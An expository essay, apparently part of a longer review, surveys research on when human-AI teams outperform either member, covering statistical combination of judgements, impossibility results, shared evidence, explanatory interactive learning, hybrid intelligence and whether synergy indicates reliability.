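Software can combine human and machine judgements that were made separately. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022), 145 people sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks sorted the same pictures. A statistical model learned from pictures with known labels how much weight to give each side's answer at each level of confidence, then combined the answers for new pictures.

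A person and a network combined in this way were often more accurate than two people or two networks. AlexNet, the oldest network, was sometimes too inaccurate to be a better partner than a second person. On the most distorted pictures, the combination was right 63.6% of the time when the software used only the two labels, and 74.8% when it also used the person's and the network's confidence and allowed for the mistakes each tended to make.

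Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. These are correlations between the confidence scores that their model assumes underlie each answer, so they aren't directly comparable with correlations between errors.

Their theory also shows how much the best possible combination could gain. It gives each side's evidence a strength, s. On a two-option question, accuracy is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A strength of 1.19 gives 80% accuracy and 2.33 gives 95%. The strength of the combined evidence is:

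s_pair = √[(s_H² + s_A² − 2ρ × s_H × s_A) / (1 − ρ²)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the scores. By this formula, two judges who are each right 80% of the time would reach 88% together if their scores were uncorrelated, 84% at a correlation of 0.4, and 81% at 0.8. These figures are well below what choosing perfectly between them would give, because both judges are sometimes confident and wrong. An expert at 80% could raise an AI from 95% to 96.8% if their scores were uncorrelated, but only to 95.1% at a correlation of 0.4. In the experiments, too, combining a person with a network was better than combining two people or two networks only if the person and the network were about equally accurate.

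This is better evidence for joint judgement than most experiments with advice have produced, and it involved no explanations. However, the participants were not specialists, and the software needed many pictures with known labels. In XIL, the software would also have to relearn how far to trust the model after each substantial correction.

### What the impossibility results rule out

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) look for the exact conditions under which a human-AI team outperforms both of its members. Their results cover any rule that combines two answers using each side's confidence. Besides accuracy, the team's performance depends on how correlated the two sides' errors are and how much more confident each side is when right than when wrong. If an AI is equally confident in all its answers, its confidence doesn't help the pair decide when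 to believe it.

According to Guo and colleagues, no such rule can beat the better member once the error correlation passes a critical value. They reason that the remaining disagreements would mostly be cases in which both members have low confidence, so confidence is no guide to which one is right. They tested this on 4,000 pairings of a person with an AI model, using the pictures from the 2022 study. Pairs below the critical value gained 4.2% on average, while pairs above it gained 0.3%, which was not significant. Gains were also larger when one member's confidence was a much better guide than the other's to whether it was right.

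These results support the general pattern, but the formulas are less reliable. The paper states that two judges who are each 80% accurate can gain from merging only if their error correlation is below 0.8. But its formula gives a critical value of 3.2 for these judges, which excludes no pair because a correlation cannot exceed 1. According to a footnote, the formula is exact only for accuracies near 50%. Another formula gives about 98% as the best result for two such judges with independent errors, although neither has the right answer on 4% of questions. A hospital should therefore not use 0.8 as a cut-off.

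*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) proves a different kind of impossibility. Choosing between two answers can never beat a standard that takes the better answer in every case. For two independent judges who are each right 80% of the time, that standard is 96%. A pair that scored 90% would fall short of it but still show synergy in the usual sense, because it would do better than either judge alone.

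A joint judgement can pass the stricter test when the answer is a number. Suppose the right dose is 10 units. If the expert says 8 and the AI says 13, their average of 10.5 is closer than either. Ferrario shows that no compromise between the two can pass when they give probabilities for a yes-or-no question. Suppose a patient has pneumonia, and the expert put the probability at 70% and the AI at 80%. A combined figure would have to be above 80% to be better than both. If the expert and the AI had started from even odds and used independent evidence, multiplying their odds of 7 to 3 and 4 to 1 would give 28 to 3, or about 90%.

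Ferrario also describes an easier result to apply, from Donahue and colleagues (2022). They assume that on each kind of case the pair's error rate lies between its members' error rates. The pair can then beat both members overall only if each member is better than the other on some kinds of case. A doctor and an AI could do this if the doctor is better with children and the AI is better with adults, but not if the AI is better with both.

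A person may also not know how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, prove that if she did know, she could gain from any useful information the AI added to her own. If she knows only that its estimates have at least some minimum link with the truth, she can be sure of gaining only if:

shared error < minimum link with the truth × share of her own estimates' variation that is noise

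The first two quantities are covariances, which measure how much two things vary together. The limit on shared error falls as her estimates become less noisy. If the minimum link is 0.5 and 20% of the variation in her estimates is noise, the shared error must be below 0.1. If only 10% is noise, it must be below 0.05.

Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated on forecasting and social science questions. Telling the model to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

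### Counting the same evidence twice

The 90% in the pneumonia example is right only if the expert and the AI used different evidence. If both relied on the same lung shadow, multiplying their odds counts the shadow twice and makes the joint estimate overconfident.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) mathematically models people who make this mistake. If the person and the AI share little evidence, the person always gains from seeing the AI's advice. If they share a moderate amount, a weak AI makes her decisions worse even though its advice contains real information, and only a stronger AI helps. If they share most of their evidence, it is always better for one of them to decide alone.

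A faithful explanation could help here, although their model does not test this inference. If the AI's heatmap highlights the shadow the doctor has already noticed, she can see that the AI's 80% adds little to her own estimate. If it highlights something she missed, she has reason to count both estimates. The statistical method can also allow for overlap, but it needs many cases with known answers first.

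Explanations can also lead to answers that neither side had before, as when the two people in the lamp example tell each other the positions of their switches. A rule that combines only their original guesses can't do this. Guo and colleagues exclude this kind of exchange from their bounds, so their impossibility result does not apply to it.

### Making the model think like its expert

Steyvers and colleagues recommend that an AI's advice be as independent as possible of human judgement. XIL seems to do the opposite, because it trains the model to use an expert's reasons. None of the XIL experiments described earlier measured the correlation between human and model errors before and after correction, so XIL's effect on it has to be inferred from how the method works.

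The table shows what might happen to 100 cases. The expert gets 80 right throughout, and all the numbers are invented.

| | Before correction | Correction removes a confounder | Correction copies the expert's blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 76 | 64 |
| Only the expert right | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Only the AI right | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| AI alone | 80 | 92 | 72 |
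| Perfect choice | 96 | 96 | 88 |
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The error correlation rises in both corrected models, but for opposite reasons. Removing the confounder fixes mistakes the expert could already see, which makes the AI much better and leaves her less to add. Copying her errors makes the AI worse, as might happen if a sugar beet expert accepted only visible spots as a sign of disease. The correlation alone would not distinguish the two, so researchers would need to check whether the AI still gets right the cases the expert gets wrong.

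The nearest test is in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026). They simulated people classifying pictures of five everyday objects and five dog breeds, with accuracy and confidence based on real people's answers. The simulated people kept their own answers when they were confident. When they were unsure, they followed the AI more readily if it tended to agree with their confident answers. People alone scored 65.1%.

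| How the researchers trained the AI | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| On all pictures equally | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| To match people's confident answers | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| On the pictures people found hard | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Switching between the matching AI and the one for hard pictures | 82.6% | 75.1% |

People working with the AI that matched people's answers did worse than people alone. When they worked with the AI trained on hard pictures, which was the least accurate by itself, the pair did better than either the people or that AI alone. People did best when paired with a system that switched between these two AIs, but they still scored over seven points lower than the switching system alone.

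This is only indirect evidence about XIL. The matching AI copied people's answers, while a corrected model usually keeps the true labels and changes its reasons. The matching AI was also trained less on the pictures that people found hard, which could explain its low score even if copying did no harm. The simulation assumes that people trust an AI more when it agrees with them, so it can't show whether real experts would behave this way.

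### From symbiosis to hybrid intelligence

The idea of a close partnership between people and computers long predates XIL. In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider compared it to the relationship between the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it, because the tree needs the wasp to reproduce and the wasp needs the tree for food. He expected people to set goals, form hypotheses and evaluate results, while computers did the routine work in between. When he recorded how he spent his time, he found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparation, such as finding information and plotting graphs.

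Licklider hoped that a partnership between people and computers would think in ways no human brain had before, but he was describing a division of labour more than a merged judgement. He also thought the partnership might be temporary, since machines could eventually outdo people at most kinds of thinking.

Dellermann and colleagues made a stronger claim in "Hybrid Intelligence" (2019). They defined hybrid intelligence as combining human and artificial intelligence to get better results than either could alone, with each side continually learning from the other.

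In a 2020 research agenda, Akata and colleagues wanted hybrid intelligence to extend people's abilities rather than replace them, and to reach goals that neither people nor machines could reach alone. They called for systems that were collaborative, adaptive, responsible and explainable. The agenda proposed future work and did not show that such systems existed.

*Towards synergistic Human-AI collaboration in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, a later survey by Punzi, Setzu and colleagues, gives XIL as an example of two-way collaboration. Ideally, they write, the person and the AI would share one representation of the whole system and understand each other's limitations. They add that nobody has shown this to be achievable with current or foreseeable technology.

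*Co-Explainers* (Herrera, García and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious recent proposal. It argues that many of the harms AI causes come from failures in how people and systems work together, such as people relying on a system too much or having no way to challenge its decision. A fixed, one-time explanation does little to address these failures. A "co-explainer" would instead explain its output, take feedback and update both its behaviour and its explanations, under rules that determine who can see and challenge what. For example, a doctor might correct a model's reliance on portable scanners, while an auditor checks a log of the change and a patient gets reasons she can dispute.

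The best argument for merging is that such an exchange, unlike a statistical rule, could reveal what each side has missed, establish which evidence they share, and carry the lesson over to later cases. Experiments in which people accept or reject advice for half an hour test almost none of this. However, Herrera and colleagues offer a position paper with no new experiments. They cite earlier research in which specialists performed better with explainable AI than with opaque AI, but this doesn't show that the specialists also outperformed the AI.

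In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of a person's mind. Their example was a man with memory loss who writes down everything he needs to know, so that the notebook does for him what memory does for others. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) draws on this tradition to treat a person and an AI as one process, whose reliability others can then assess.

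But in the original argument, the man trusts his notebook automatically, whereas an expert in XIL is supposed to inspect the model's reasons and reject the bad ones. If she began to accept them as readily as her own memories, she and the model would be closer to merging in this philosophical sense, but she would also adopt the model's mistakes.

### What limits merging

Explanations can convey only what both sides can express. A dermatologist can't always put into words what she sees in a mole, and a network may use a pattern that has no name. A statistical rule can still use her diagnosis, because it requires only an estimate of how often she is right. An exchange that accepted only reasons she could state might lose the knowledge the model most lacks.

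The expert also has less to contribute as the AI's lead grows. If the AI is right 99% of the time, she is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, she can correct it in 0.8% of cases. To beat the AI's accuracy, she would have to pick the right side in over 96% of their disagreements. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why, apart from ethical and legal reasons, a person should take part when she could do better by always following the AI. In the model by Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, leaving decisions to the AI eventually becomes the best option if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it.

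However, the AI's lead may be smaller than it looks. A plant physiologist ruled out the gel as a valid reason for the sugar beet network's predictions, even though the uncorrected network scored so well on ordinary test images that an expert seemed to have almost nothing to add. An expert may therefore remain useful for checking what a test measures long after she has stopped improving individual predictions.

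Responsibility is harder to merge than predictions. Punzi and colleagues hold that machines should only assist and people should keep complete control, citing the European Union's ethics guidelines and its then-proposed AI Act. But a doctor can be in control without being able to tell when a much more accurate AI is wrong. If she overrules it, she will usually be mistaken, and if she always follows it, she is answering for decisions she did not really make. The hospital and the developer could share the responsibility, but somebody would still have to decide in advance who answers for which mistakes.

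### Synergy as evidence of reliability

Ferrario and colleagues question whether synergy should be the goal. A doctor who is right 40% of the time and an AI that is right 45% of the time show synergy if they reach 50% together, but no patient should rely on them. A gain in overall accuracy can hide worse results for one group of patients, or take so much time that it isn't worth having. Synergy also can't guide a decision about a current patient, because researchers can measure it only once they know the right answers.

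Ferrario and colleagues add that the concept lacks a theory of how an exchange produces a better answer. They consider one recent attempt, the framework in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026), useful as a vocabulary but too general to specify how a pair should work.

Their alternative is to ask whether a patient has good reason to accept the pair's answer. She does if the process behind it is reliable, meaning that it usually gives adequate results in cases like hers. Past synergy is one sign of reliability, as are tests at different hospitals, checks for unfair errors, staff training, and monitoring after each update. They call synergy "evidential rather than constitutive", meaning that it supports the claim that the pair is reliable but does not make it so. For example, a doctor who always accepts the answers of a perfect AI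 can never outperform it, but the patient can still rely on the result.

One reply is that perfect AIs are rare, and Ferrario and colleagues call this case degenerate. They mention that one could avoid it by requiring only that a pair do at least as well as its better member. But a doctor who copied a better AI would then pass while adding nothing. The objection about timing is also weaker than it seems, because every measure of accuracy needs known answers, including the measures they would use as evidence of reliability.

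A patient and a hospital also face different questions. Suppose the AI alone is right 95% of the time and the doctor with the AI 93%. The patient may have good reason to accept the pair's diagnosis. The hospital still has to justify involving the doctor in every case, and it cannot do so by claiming that the pair is more accurate than the AI alone. It might answer that she catches the most dangerous errors or that somebody has to be accountable.
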